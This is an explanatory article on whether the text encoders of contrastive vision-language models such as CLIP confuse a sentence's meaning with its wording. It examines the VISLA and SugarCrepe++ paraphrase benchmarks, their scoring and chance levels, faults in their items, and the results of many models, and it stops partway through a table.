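# Do the text encoders of vision-language models confuse a sentence's meaning with its wording and word order?

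## How does a vision-language model represent a sentence, and what would it mean to understand a paraphrase?

A vision-language model is a machine-learning system that works with pictures and text together. One large family of these models is trained contrastively, which means that training moves a picture's representation closer to that of its own caption and further from those of other pictures' captions. The standard example is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in January 2021 and trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*). CLIP can search a photo collection for pictures that match a typed sentence. It can also sort pictures into categories it was not specifically trained to recognise, by comparing each picture with phrases such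 as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and choosing the best match. Both uses depend on how the model turns text into numbers.

### From a caption to a vector

CLIP consists of two separate neural networks. The image encoder turns a picture into an embedding, which is a vector, or list of numbers (512 of them in ViT-B/32, a small and much-studied version). The text encoder turns a caption into an embedding of the same length.

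CLIP first splits a caption into words or pieces of words, called tokens, and adds a marker at each end, with a limit of 77 tokens in all. The tokens then pass through twelve layers. In each layer, each token updates its state with information from earlier tokens but not later ones, so only the end marker can draw on the whole caption. CLIP applies one linear map to the end marker's state in the last layer and discards the states of all the other tokens, which leaves a single vector whatever the sentence's length or grammar.

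CLIP scores how well an image matches a caption by computing the cosine similarity of their embeddings, cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u||v|). This is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so it doesn't depend on their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The image and text encoders don't interact before this step, so two captions with the same embedding get the same score against every image.

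### What the training compares

CLIP learns from batches of image-caption pairs. In a batch of N pairs, the model computes the cosine of every image with every caption, which gives N matching pairs and N² − N wrong ones. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each batch held about a billion wrong pairings. With I for image embeddings and T for caption embeddings, the loss, which is the number that training tries to make small, is:

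$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\cos(I_i,T_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\cos(I_i,T_j)/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{\cos(I_i,T_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\cos(I_j,T_i)/\tau}}\right]$$

The left-hand fraction scores the model on choosing the right caption for an image from N captions, and the right-hand fraction scores it on choosing the right image for a caption. The temperature τ is a small positive number, learned with the model's other parameters, that magnifies differences between cosines. *Generative Models* (2026), a survey, notes that the only supervision is which caption goes with which image.

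A batch of three pairs is enough to see it work. The cosines below are invented, and τ is 0.1.

| | "The cat is under the table" | "A white horse pulls a trolley" | "A tractor and two boats beside the water" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture of the cat | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Picture of the horse | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Picture of the tractor | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

Dividing the horse picture's row by 0.1 gives 1, 3 and 2, whose exponentials are 2.7, 20.1 and 7.4. The right caption's share of the total is 20.1 out of 30.2, or 0.67, which has a negative logarithm of 0.41. The rows for the cat and the tractor give 0.17 and 0.24. The same calculation down the columns gives 0.24, 0.24 and 0.35. The loss is the average of these six negative logarithms, 0.27. If training lowered the cosine between the horse picture and the tractor caption from 0.20 to 0.10, the loss would drop to 0.22.

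All nine numbers in the table compare a picture with a caption. Neither the table nor the formula includes the cosine between the cat caption and the horse caption. SigLIP, a later model from Google, uses a different loss that treats each image-caption pair separately, but this loss doesn't compare captions with one another either.

Two captions can match a picture equally well without being close to each other. Suppose a second true caption, "the table is above the cat", also has a cosine of 0.30 with the picture of the cat. Each caption vector then has a fixed part along the direction of the picture and a remainder perpendicular to it. The cosine between the two captions is 0.09 + 0.91 × cos φ, where φ is the angle between the remainders. It can be anything from 1 down to −0.82 without changing either caption's score with the picture. *Cross the Gap* (Mistretta, Baldrati and colleagues,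 2025) makes this argument in terms of distance, meaning one minus the cosine. If two captions of the same thing both lie at distance r from an image, the distance between them may be anywhere from 0 to 2r. (For cosine distance the exact upper limit is 2r(2 − r), which is larger than 2r whenever r is below 1.) *IsoCLIP* (2026) reaches a similar result by splitting the loss into parts and showing that the part involving only one kind of input just keeps the vectors at unit length.

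Herzog and Wang (2026) give a good reply to this argument in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*. They point out that it uses a single anchor, whereas training compares each embedding with a great many. One distance leaves a point free to move around a circle, but enough distances fix its position. In a space of 512 dimensions, the cosines between an image vector and 512 linearly independent text vectors determine the image vector completely. Herzog and Wang derived and tested this for images, but the algebra also holds when images and text are swapped.

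Two captions with the same meaning are true of exactly the same pictures. A perfect matcher would score them alike against every picture, so by the lighthouse argument it would have to give them the same vector. But actual training only requires the matching caption to score highest in its row and column, on a finite set of captions that mostly come with one picture each. The closeness of two captions is therefore a by-product of their separate comparisons with images, and whether it tracks meaning has to be measured. Models can also be trained directly to place paraphrases close together. *Enhancing Compositional Reasoning in CLIP via Reconstruction and Alignment of Text Descriptions* (2025) adds a second loss that trains the model to match each caption to its own paraphrase rather than to the paraphrases of the other captions in the batch.

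### Same meaning, different form

The lexical form of a sentence is the set of words it uses, and its syntactic form is the order and grammatical arrangement of those words. *SUGARCREPE++ Dataset* (Dumpala, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2024) defines two sentences as semantically equivalent if each can be inferred from the other. Sentences that only share a topic are semantically similar, which is a weaker relation. Older collections do not clearly separate the two. For instance, the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus labels some pairs as equivalent although they give different information about the same topic.

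Two captions are paraphrases only if each entails the other. "The cat is under the wooden table" entails "the cat is under the table", but the reverse does not hold, so adding "wooden" produces a caption that is not a paraphrase, even if both captions fit the photograph.

A writer can change a caption's form in several ways without changing its meaning. The mildest is to swap one expression for a synonym, such as "beside the water" for "next to the water", which leaves the grammar unchanged.

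Replacing the relation word with its antonym also preserves the meaning, provided that the two nouns swap places. *VISLA Benchmark* by Dumpala, Jaiswal and colleagues (2024), an earlier paper by the same group, gives the example of "the cat is under the table" becoming "the table is above the cat". This kind of paraphrase is the most demanding because either change alone would make the caption false. Changing only the relation gives "the cat is above the table", and swapping only the nouns gives "the table is under the cat". To recognize the paraphrase, an encoder has to register both changes and the fact that they cancel out.

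The passive voice reorders a sentence but barely changes its main words. For example, "A family are playing frisbee on the beach" becomes "The frisbee is being played on the beach by a family". In the passive version, small words such as "being" and "by" indicate who does what.

Reordering clauses does something similar on a larger scale. "A guy holding a skateboard is speaking into a microphone" can become "The guy is speaking into the microphone while holding a skateboard". In long captions, whole sentences can swap places. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) uses this change to test how much a text encoder depends on word position.

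These kinds of paraphrase are worth distinguishing because a model may handle one and fail on another. In *PSF-Med* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about medical images, substituting words flipped 6 to 8% of the answers, while restructuring the question, for example into the passive, flipped 10 to 15%. These figures do not carry over to CLIP, which produces scores rather than answers. A paraphrase often combines several kinds of change. Dumpala and colleagues, for example, pair "A tractor and two boats beside the water" with "Couple of boats and a tractor located next to the water", which changes both the wording and the order.

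### Nearly the same words, different meaning

A much smaller edit can change what a caption means. Replacing "beside" with "far from" in the tractor caption makes it describe another scene, though every other word stays the same. Swapping two words can also change the meaning. "The guy holding the microphone is speaking into the skateboard" has the same people, objects and actions as the caption above but describes a different scene. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Hardness of Vision-Language Compositionality from A Token-level Causal Lens*, define these two operations in terms of concepts (objects, attributes and relations). A swap exchanges two concepts of the same type within the caption, and a replacement substitutes a new concept for an old one. For example, they say CLIP may confuse "a bulb in the grass" with "grass in a bulb". They also prove that a text encoder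 can satisfy CLIP's training objective perfectly and still be insensitive to such changes.

A look-alike is a caption that shares most of its words with the true caption but means something else. Swapping words within the true caption makes the closest look-alikes, because an encoder that mostly ignored word order could hardly tell the two captions apart. Ignoring word order is usually called bag-of-words behaviour.

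The first figure in *VISLA Benchmark* shows how badly word-counting can mislead. Under a photograph of a horse and trolley stand three captions:

- "There is a white horse pulling a trolley behind it."
- "The trolley is being pulled by a white horse in front of it."
- "There is a white horse pulling a trolley in front of it."

The first two captions are equivalent and the third is false. The two true captions share 6 of the 16 distinct words that appear in either. The false caption shares 8 of 12 with the first true caption and 9 of 15 with the second, so its vocabulary overlaps more with each true caption's than theirs do with each other.

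A paraphrase can change much of a caption's wording or word order without changing its meaning, while a small edit can change the meaning. If a text encoder represents meaning rather than form, a caption's vector should have a higher cosine similarity with that of its paraphrase than with that of a similarly worded caption that means something different. Tests that use three captions at a time check this.

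A single cosine similarity means little without another to compare it with. Garg and Shani (2026), in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, changed one relation in a caption, such as "on" to "beneath", and compared the end-marker states of CLIP ViT-B/32 before and after. The average cosine was 0.992, compared with 0.943 after a change of colour. This does not by itself show that the encoder neglects relations, because the captions run to as many as five short sentences, and changing a relation affects only one of them, while changing a colour affects every sentence that mentions the object. A cat on a table and a cat beneath it also make for similar pictures, so a model trained to match captions to pictures has some reason to keep the two captions close. A cosine of 0.992 would be harmless if paraphrases scored 0.999, but if they scored 0.95, the encoder would be responding more to a change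 of wording than to a change of fact.

### What depends on the answer

Someone searching for images of a man speaking into a microphone with a skateboard in his hand wants the same results however they phrase the query, and wants pictures with the wrong arrangement to rank lower. Tran and Rossetto (2025) report in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* that minor variations in a query can greatly change the ranking of the best matches, and they name content moderation among the uses at risk. If a filter compares uploads with a written description and blocks everything above some score, rewording the description changes which pictures get through, and a description of a dog biting a child may catch much the same pictures as one of a child biting a dog. People who assemble training data also use CLIP scores to discard pictures whose captions seem not to match, so a picture with an accurate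 but unusually worded caption could be discarded.

Some image generators also depend on these encoders. The first versions of Stable Diffusion, an open model that draws pictures from written prompts, used CLIP's text encoder to turn the prompt into numbers. They used the states of all the tokens, not only the final vector, so findings about the single vector apply to them only in part.

*VISLA Benchmark*, published in April 2024 by Sri Harsha Dumpala and colleagues, set the question for much of the later work. They examined examples that models got right with the image present but wrong from the captions alone, and found that simple reordering with synonyms and antonyms was enough to mislead the text encoder. They wrote that their observations "may suggest" that the text encoders of vision-language models "struggle to differentiate semantics from syntactics". The hedge is fair because most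 of their captions change words and word order at the same time. "Syntactics" here therefore covers both, and the examples don't show which of the two the encoders follow.

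## How can a test separate what a caption means from how it is worded?

Sentences with similar meanings usually share words, and vice versa, so an encoder that only counted words would get many comparisons right. To find out whether an encoder does more than that, a test needs captions that are similar in wording but different in meaning, or the reverse, as in the example of the white horse and the trolley.

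### What earlier tests left out

Researchers had tested text encoders on sentence pairs for years before VISLA. The Semantic Textual Similarity benchmark scores each pair from 0 to 5 for closeness in meaning, and an encoder does well if its cosine similarities follow those scores. But Dumpala and colleagues point out that a simple baseline measuring only word overlap already gives reasonable estimates of similarity. An encoder can therefore do well on such a benchmark while relying on wording. Quora Question Pairs treats two questions as equivalent if they have the same answer, and recognising that can take knowledge of the world as well as of language.

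Tests of vision-language models used pictures, and most gave the model a picture with two captions, one true and one a look-alike. The model gets an item right if the true caption has the higher similarity with the picture. VISLA grew out of one such test, *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which has 7,512 items with pictures and true captions from COCO, a large collection of captioned everyday photographs. One item pairs the tractor caption with a version that replaces "beside" with "far from". With two captions per item, guessing scores 50%.

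Hsieh and colleagues built SugarCrepe because models could pass the older two-caption tests without the picture. Those tests made their incorrect captions by rule, for example by swapping or shuffling words, which produced captions such as "The grass is eating the horse" and "Empty zebras". Hsieh and colleagues took two text-only models, one that estimates how plausible a sentence is and one that checks its grammar, and had each pick the caption it scored higher. On 9 of 10 tasks, a text-only model did better than the best of 17 CLIP models that had the picture.

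To make SugarCrepe's look-alikes, ChatGPT was told to change the scene in each caption but keep the sentence fluent and sensible. People then compared each look-alike with its picture and removed any that were still true. (If the caption is "a man and a child sitting on a sofa", changing "child" to "girl" may leave it correct.) Finally, Hsieh and colleagues measured the gaps in plausibility and grammar between each true caption and its look-alike. They dropped items until each combination of gaps was about as common as the same combination with the two captions' scores swapped. After that, choosing the more plausible caption was no better than chance.

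This made SugarCrepe harder to cheat on, but it still contained no paraphrases. A model passes the tractor item if the picture's vector is closer to "beside the water" than to "far from the water". The item doesn't test how the model would score the paraphrase that begins "Couple of boats", which is just as true. ALBEF, which has several training objectives besides the contrastive one, outscored CLIP on all five kinds of SugarCrepe item that Dumpala and colleagues compared. It scored lower than CLIP on all five when a paraphrase also had to score higher than the look-alike.

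Two captions also can't test a text encoder on its own, because they have only one cosine between them.

### Adding a paraphrase

Each item in VISLA has a picture, a true caption, a paraphrase of that caption, and a caption with similar wording but a different meaning. Dumpala and colleagues built the benchmark's two parts in different ways.

The 973 general items are based on SugarCrepe, and Llama 7B, an open language model, wrote the paraphrase for each. The prompt gave the model a role, rules (mainly to keep the positions of things the same) and a few worked examples, including the cat under the table. A second prompt had a language model check each paraphrase against the original and rewrite it if the two disagreed. A human expert then chose the best version and made small edits.

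The 640 spatial items came from Visual Spatial Reasoning, a collection of COCO pictures that marks each caption's subject, object and relation. For each caption, the team looked for another caption of the same picture with the subject and object exchanged, such as "The basket contains the cat" for "The cat is in the basket". To find similarly worded captions, they ranked all the captions in the collection by the share of words they had in common with the original and kept the top three. Human experts then picked one of the three or rewrote it. Most items needed editing.

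The same group presented SugarCrepe++ at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2024. It is larger and sorts its 4,757 items by how the look-alike differs from the original caption.

| Kind | Items | Original caption | Paraphrase | Look-alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap object | 245 | A close up of a dog with a car in the back | A car in the background of a close-up photo of a dog | A close up of a car with a dog in the back |
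| Swap attribute | 666 | A yellow cat is sitting on a green blanket | The green blanket is positioned beneath the yellow cat | A green cat is sitting on a yellow blanket |
| Replace object | 1,652 | A pan with carrots, apples, meat, and potatoes | The pan contains meat, carrots, potatoes and apples | A pan with carrots, apples, meat, and squash |
| Replace attribute | 788 | Two pieces of hard luggage are seen here | A couple of pieces of hard luggage are visible in this location | Two pieces of soft luggage are seen here |
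| Replace relation | 1,406 | A person sitting on a bed looking at a book | A person looking at a book while sitting on a bed | A person leaning against a bed looking at a book |

The original captions and look-alikes come from SugarCrepe. Dumpala and colleagues left out SugarCrepe's two kinds of look-alike that add something to the caption, because spotting them may require the picture. For example, "A red fire hydrant on a city sidewalk" and the same caption with a trash can added could both be true of one photograph.

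Mistral 7B, another open model, wrote the new paraphrases. A program sent back for rewriting any that copied the original or included extra text. A second copy of Mistral, with a different prompt, then checked from the captions alone whether each paraphrase kept the meaning. If it didn't, the process started again. Finally, two human experts corrected the results, checked each set of captions against its picture, and settled disagreements by discussion.

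The corrections mattered because Mistral often got the difficult part wrong, exchanging the two nouns in a caption without reversing the relation between them. Given "Two bear cubs are playing on a log", it placed the log above the cubs. Given a caption about a dog with its water dish in front of it, Mistral put the dog in front of the dish. It also invented details, such as a couch under a woman playing a video game. The prompt itself contains a faulty worked example, which lists "The plane flies below the bright white clouds" as a paraphrase of itself.

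### The scoring rules and the chance level

Call the picture I, the original caption P₁, the paraphrase P₂ and the look-alike N. In the image-text test, both true captions must match the picture better than the look-alike does:

$$\text{image-text hit} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \cos(I,P_1) > \cos(I,N) \text{ and } \cos(I,P_2) > \cos(I,N)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The text-only test makes two comparisons as well, one starting from each true caption:

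$$\text{text-only hit} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \cos(P_1,P_2) > \cos(N,P_2) \text{ and } \cos(P_2,P_1) > \cos(N,P_1)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A model's score is the percentage of items that are hits. VISLA describes its rule as ranking the look-alike last, which is equivalent.

This example applies the rules to the white horse, using invented cosines. The look-alike replaces "behind" in the original with "in front of".

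| Pair | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Original and paraphrase | 0.93 |
| Paraphrase and look-alike | 0.91 |
| Original and look-alike | 0.97 |
| Picture and original | 0.31 |
| Picture and paraphrase | 0.28 |
| Picture and look-alike | 0.30 |

The paraphrase is closer to the original (0.93) than to the look-alike (0.91), as it should be. But the original is closer to the look-alike (0.97) than to the paraphrase (0.93), so the item fails the text-only test. It also fails the image-text test, because the picture matches the look-alike (0.30) better than the paraphrase (0.28). SugarCrepe would have counted the item as a success because the picture matches the original (0.31) better than the look-alike. In Dumpala and colleagues' actual tests, none of the 34 vision-language models and 20 text-only models picked out the equivalent pair in this item.

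In the text-only test, the comparison that starts from the original is usually the harder one, because the look-alike is an edited copy of the original. On VISLA's general items, the CLIP ViT-B/32 text encoder passed that comparison 35.5% of the time and both comparisons 34.6% of the time, so adding the other comparison lowered the pass rate by only 0.9 percentage points.

Random guessing would score one third on each test. The text-only test counts a hit when cos(P₁,P₂) is the largest of three cosines, and if the three are random, each is equally likely to be the largest. The image-text test counts a hit when the picture's similarity to the look-alike is the smallest of three, which happens in two of the six possible orders. Each test requires two comparisons to come out right, and a guesser has a 50% chance on each, but the chance of getting both right isn't 25% because the two comparisons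 share a number.

An encoder can also do worse than guessing. If it ignored word order completely, the original and the look-alike in the dog and car item would have identical vectors, because they consist of exactly the same words. Their cosine would be 1, which the paraphrase could never beat. The encoder would also fail the image-text test, because the picture would have the same cosine with both captions and a tie doesn't count as correct. A score well below a third therefore means that something is pushing the encoder towards the look-alike.

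How low a score must be to count as "well below" chance depends on the number of items. Random guessing would score between about 27% and 39% on the 245 swap-object items 95% of the time, and between about 31% and 36% on the 1,406 replace-relation items.

### How good are the items?

The test works only if the paraphrase looks less like the original than the look-alike does. Dumpala and colleagues checked this by multiplying two scores between 0 and 1. The first, which they call lexical similarity, depends on how many edits it takes to turn one sentence into the other. The second compares the sentences' grammatical trees. The product was between 0.2 and 0.4 for most pairs of original and paraphrase, and above 0.75 for most pairs of original and look-alike.

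The captions differ as intended, but the lexical score also reflects word order, because edit distance rises when the same words move. One pair in the dataset describes a room with a white chair, books, shelves and a television, first with "in this room" at the end and then with it at the start. Of the 13 distinct words across the two captions, 11 appear in both, yet their lexical similarity is only 0.27. A paraphrase with a low score may use different words, the same words in another order, or both. The test can therefore show that an encoder follows form rather than meaning, but not whether it follows word choice or word order.

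There is also a gap in the design. The three captions in an item make three pairs, which fill three of four possible boxes:

| | Similar wording | Different wording |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | (none) | original and paraphrase |
| Different meaning | original and look-alike | paraphrase and look-alike |

By design, no pair of captions in SugarCrepe++ has both similar wording and the same meaning. This makes little difference to a model like CLIP, which never trained on such items. But a model that had learned to push apart any two captions with many words in common would pass the harder of the two text-only comparisons without using meaning at all, and no item would expose this. Some training methods do push similarly worded captions away from true ones, so a gain on SugarCrepe++ after such training is weaker evidence than it seems.

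Some items also have faults. In one, the original describes a black and white photograph of a classroom that is "a bit out of focus" on the right. The paraphrase leaves out "black and white", so the original does not follow from it, and the pair fails the dataset's definition of equivalence. The look-alike keeps "black and white" but changes right to left. An encoder that places the original nearer to the look-alike than to the paraphrase is therefore wrong about the side but right about the colour. In another item, the original has brick around a kitchen sink and "by the oven", while the paraphrase has brick surrounding both.

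"In front of" causes a subtler problem because it can have two meanings. One original caption is "A street light in front of a colorful train on a bridge", and its look-alike swaps the train and the light. If "in front of" means nearer the camera, only one caption can be true. But it can also mean ahead of the train's engine. If the light is ahead of the engine and the scene is viewed from the side, the train could still be nearer the camera, and both captions would be true. A photograph can show which meaning is intended, but the text-only test doesn't include one.

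These three items are weak evidence of how common such faults are in the whole dataset, because they all come from a figure of five examples that most models got wrong, where faulty items are more likely to appear. The human scores are better evidence. Four graduate students each took 150 random items, 30 of each kind, and picked out the look-alike. They were right 93% to 98% of the time from the captions alone, depending on the kind, and 97% to 100% of the time with the picture, so most items seem clear to a careful reader.

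The human scores are less reliable as a benchmark for models. Each is based on only 120 answers, so one mistake changes it by almost a percentage point, and all the participants came from Dumpala and colleagues' own research group. The paper also gives the text-only score for replaced objects as 95% in one place and 97% in others. The students had an easier task than the models, because they knew that exactly one caption was wrong and could compare all three, whereas an encoder turns each caption into a vector separately. Dumpala and colleagues say that the human scores might not be directly comparable with those of the models.

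The paper reports 245 swap-object items, but CLIP's image-text score of 45.18% doesn't correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 245. It matches 103 out of 228, and nearly all the other scores in the main table of vision-language models also match a whole number out of 228. The text-only models' scores fit 245, so the two groups were apparently tested on slightly different sets of items.

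### Can a model pass without the picture?

SugarCrepe's balancing step was meant to stop blind models, which see the captions but not the image, from succeeding, but it worked only against the two models its makers used. *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar* (Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues, 2025), a review of 17 benchmarks, used blind models that estimate how probable a text is and took the more probable caption as the answer. These included LLaMA2-13B, a general language model, and captioning models trained for the review, some with extra training on COCO captions.

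On SugarCrepe, CLIP averaged 72.9% with the picture, while the best captioner tested without it averaged 82.4%. Much of that gap comes from the two kinds of item that add something to the caption, on which the captioner scored almost 100%. Its score was an average per token, which already allows for length, so it rated the wrong captions as less plausible, not just longer. LLaMA2-13B relied on length. It scored 92% to 94% on these items by total probability, which counts against longer captions, but 52% or less by probability per token. SugarCrepe++ dropped both kinds of item. Among the five kinds it kept, the captioner still beat CLIP on three (swap object, swap attribute and replace relation), and CLIP won on the other two.

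According to Udandarao and colleagues, the problem with such benchmarks is that people wrote the true captions and a program or a language model wrote the false ones, so the two groups differ in style as well as in truth. Filtering the captions with one model doesn't remove the difference for other models. The grammar checker that Hsieh and colleagues used to balance SugarCrepe scored 52.7% on it, close to chance, but two related models with different training scored about 68%, and a less closely related one scored 79.5%.

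This concern carries over to at least the image-text test in SugarCrepe++, a three-caption benchmark that inherited its look-alikes from SugarCrepe. The review includes SugarCrepe++ among its 17 benchmarks but gives blind accuracies only for SugarCrepe, VALSE and VL-Checklist. It also recommends using several true and false captions per picture, and cites SugarCrepe++ as an example. The white horse item from VISLA illustrates the concern. A reader could reject its look-alike without seeing the picture, because horses don't pull trolleys that are in front of them.

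Dumpala and colleagues repeated the balancing check on SugarCrepe++. The plausibility model scored 36.5% on the replace kinds and 40.0% on the swap kinds, and the grammar checker scored close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. They concluded that language biases can't solve the dataset. But SugarCrepe had already been balanced so that neither of these models worked as a shortcut. Five larger models that generate text about images did better in another of the paper's experiments, which replaced the pictures with random noise and scored each caption by how likely the model was to produce it. These models averaged 41% to 45% overall and reached 51% to 54% on the swap-attribute items, where CLIP scored 45% with the real pictures. An image-text score on SugarCrepe++ should therefore be compared with the score a model can get without seeing the picture, as well as with the one third expected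 from guessing.

The text-only test has no picture to ignore. Knowing that one caption is odd doesn't directly help, because the score depends on which two captions are closest, not on which is most probable. An encoder might still gain a little if it places odd sentences away from ordinary ones. But the easiest shortcut is to match captions by their words, which in these items leads to the look-alike caption.

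## How often do text encoders prefer the look-alike to the paraphrase?

How often a text encoder prefers the look-alike depends mostly on what the look-alike changes. The text encoder of CLIP ViT-B/32 passes the text-only test on 84% of items when the look-alike replaces one object with another, but on only 20% when it swaps two objects. On the other 80% of swap items, at least one of the two true captions has a higher cosine similarity with the look-alike than with the other true caption.

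### Scores by kind of change

The table gives text-only scores for five models that Dumpala and colleagues tested. CLIP and LAION CLIP learned from the contrastive loss alone. LAION CLIP trained on 2 billion captioned web pictures from the public LAION collection, and its text encoder is RoBERTa, a network first developed for text alone. FLAVA, ALBEF and BLIP learned from the contrastive loss and from judging whether a picture and a caption belong together. FLAVA and ALBEF also learned to fill in hidden words, and BLIP learned to write captions.

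| Text-only score (%) | Swapped objects | Swapped attributes | Replaced objects | Replaced attributes | Replaced relations | VISLA general | VISLA spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.7 | 93.3 | 95 or 97 | 98.3 | 96.7 | – | – |
| FLAVA | 45.2 | 57.8 | 94.4 | 72.5 | 58.0 | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| LAION CLIP (RoBERTa) | 29.4 | 52.7 | 94.6 | 80.5 | 57.8 | 53.3 | 36.3 |
| BLIP | 31.1 | 53.0 | 89.0 | 75.1 | 57.5 | 44.9 | 39.4 |
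| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 19.7 | 33.0 | 83.7 | 59.1 | 38.6 | 34.6 | 30.2 |
| ALBEF | 10.1 | 18.9 | 55.6 | 30.3 | 30.7 | 28.3 | 25.8 |
| Guessing | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |

The first five columns come from SugarCrepe++ and the last two from VISLA. A single overall score would hide most of the differences between columns. CLIP scores 56% when all the SugarCrepe++ items are pooled and 47% when the five kinds are averaged. The pooled score is higher because a third of the items replace an object.

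The best models do as well as people on replaced objects but fall far behind on everything else. SegCLIP, a version of CLIP with extra training on dividing pictures into regions, has one of the widest gaps, passing 95.2% of the replaced-object items and 25.4% of the swapped-object items.

Some of the variation in scores between models correlates with the amount of training data. ALBEF (14 million training pairs), ALIP (15 million) and the smaller version of X-VLM (4 million) are among the lowest scorers. Dumpala and colleagues caution that the models differ in too many ways at once for firm conclusions. The cleanest comparison is between the two versions of X-VLM, which share a design and a set of training tasks. Going from 4 million to 16 million pairs raised X-VLM's score on replaced objects from 67.1% to 92.1% and on replaced attributes from 40.7% to 70.4%. On swapped objects the score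 rose only from 11.0% to 18.9%, still well below chance.

A bigger model doesn't help by itself. OpenAI trained seven CLIP models, ranging from 102 million to 623 million parameters, on the same 400 million image-text pairs. All seven score between 16.7% and 21.5% on swapped objects and between 38.1% and 39.8% on replaced relations. The largest model has the lowest score on swapped objects, replaced objects and replaced attributes.

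### Which scores differ from guessing

An encoder that picked the closest pair at random would pass a third of the items, give or take some luck. For n items, the standard error of that third is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac23}{n}}$$

which is 3.1 percentage points for 228 items. A guesser would pass about 76 of the 228, and CLIP passes 45. That is 4.4 standard errors too few, and luck alone would produce a score that low less than once in 100,000 tries. So the failures on swapped objects have a direction: the look-alike is closer more often than chance allows.

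The published scores for vision-language models are consistent with 228 swap-object items rather than the 245 that the paper lists, but this makes little difference to the result. *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025) reran the same encoder and got 19.2% (47 out of 245), and its scores for the other four kinds are all within half a point of the originals.

CLIP passes 220 of the 666 swapped-attribute items, almost exactly the 222 expected from guessing. Its cosines are fixed, so it passes and fails the same items every time. Its vectors needn't be random, because an encoder that follows meaning on some captions and shared wording on others could also score a third.

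CLIP passes 543 of the 1,406 items with a replaced relation, 74 more than expected from guessing. That is 4.2 standard errors above chance, so the encoder does pick up something about relations, though it still fails about six items in ten.

Low scores on swapped objects are common across models. Of the 12 models with text-only scores in the main comparison, 11 score below a third, nine of them by more than two standard errors. The exception, FLAVA, scores 45.2%, which is less than half the human score. Dumpala and colleagues also tested 15 variants of CLIP, including those that other groups trained on larger datasets. All 15 score below a third, and the best reaches 30.3%.

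CLIP passes 45 of the swapped-object items. An encoder that ignored word order would pass almost none of them, so word order does change CLIP's vectors. For most items, though, the change is too small or goes in the wrong direction.

### Which changes mislead the encoders

Replacing an object is the easiest change to detect because the look-alike then names something that neither true caption mentions. For the caption about a pan of food, the look-alike replaces potatoes with squash, while the paraphrase lists the original four foods in a different order. An encoder can match the original to the paraphrase by tracking which things each caption mentions.

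Replacing an attribute, as in "soft luggage", keeps the objects the same, and CLIP's score drops from 83.7% to 59.1%. Replacing a relation, such as "sitting on a bed" with "leaning against a bed", keeps the person, the bed and the book the same, and the score drops further to 38.6%. Eleven of the 12 models show this order. The exception is ALBEF, which scores about 30% on both attributes and relations.

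The size of the edit doesn't seem to explain the difference. In one pair of captions from Dumpala and colleagues, "zebras" becomes "horses", with a lexical similarity of 0.91, and in another, "with white furniture" becomes "without white furniture", with a similarity of 0.95. Both edits alter one word and leave the grammatical tree the same, but the first changes what is in the scene, which the encoders mostly detect. This fits Garg and Shani's finding that changing a relation moved CLIP's vector less than changing a colour did. The comparison between kinds of edit is imperfect, though, because each kind has its own paraphrases, and some may be further from the original than others.

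Swaps are harder still, because the look-alike needs no new words. For example, most models failed an item with the caption "A street light in front of a colorful train on a bridge". The look-alike exchanges the light and the train and uses the same ten distinct words. The paraphrase, which begins "A colorful train is on a bridge" and ends "with a street light in front of it", also contains all ten and adds only "is", "with" and "it". The vocabulary gives an encoder almost no help, so the encoder has to work out from the word order that the light is in front of the train in two of the captions and behind it in the third. The item isn't ideal, because "in front of" can have two meanings here, but the average scores on swaps don't depend on it.

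All 12 models do better on swapped attributes than on swapped objects, possibly because a sentence with swapped adjectives often describes a different kind of thing. In the cat and blanket example, the look-alike contains a green cat, which is rare in photographs and their captions. By contrast, when the objects are swapped to give a close-up of a car with a dog behind it, the car and dog are the same ordinary ones as in the original, only in different positions.

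*The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (2026) links the difficulty of swaps to the text vectors. For 14 contrastive models and the 4,757 SugarCrepe items that swap or replace something, it measures the distance between the vectors of each true caption and its look-alike. Swapped captions tend to have the smallest distances. When the models had to choose between the two captions for a picture, 73% of their errors fell in the half of the items with the smaller distances. Accuracy rose from near chance in the tenth of items with the smallest distances to 93% in the tenth with the largest.

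That experiment used pictures, but the same distance also sets the difficulty of the text-only test. For vectors of length 1,

$$\cos(P_1, N) = 1 - \frac{d^2}{2}$$

where P₁ is the original caption and N the look-alike. If the two are 0.2 apart, their cosine is 0.98, and a paraphrase has to score above 0.98 with the original to pass. At a distance of 0.6 the bar is only 0.82. An encoder can therefore fail an item either because it places the paraphrase too far away or because it places the look-alike too close. The percentages in the table don't separate these two faults.

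### Why captions about position are harder

On VISLA, CLIP scores 34.6% on the general items and 30.2% on the spatial ones. Neither score is clearly different from chance, since the standard error for guessing is 1.5 points on the 973 general items and 1.9 points on the 640 spatial ones. All 12 models score lower on the spatial items, where the best, BLIP-2, reaches only 40.6%. FLAVA has the highest score on the general items, 56.3%, but gets 28.4% on the spatial ones, 2.6 standard errors below guessing.

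Dumpala and colleagues also report the two halves of the text-only test separately, which helps to locate the problem. They relabelled the true captions in each item so that the first always has more wording in common with the look-alike. CLIP passes each half this often:

| Which comparison | General items | Spatial items |
|---|---|---|
| Starting from the true caption that is more like the look-alike | 35.5% | 35.8% |
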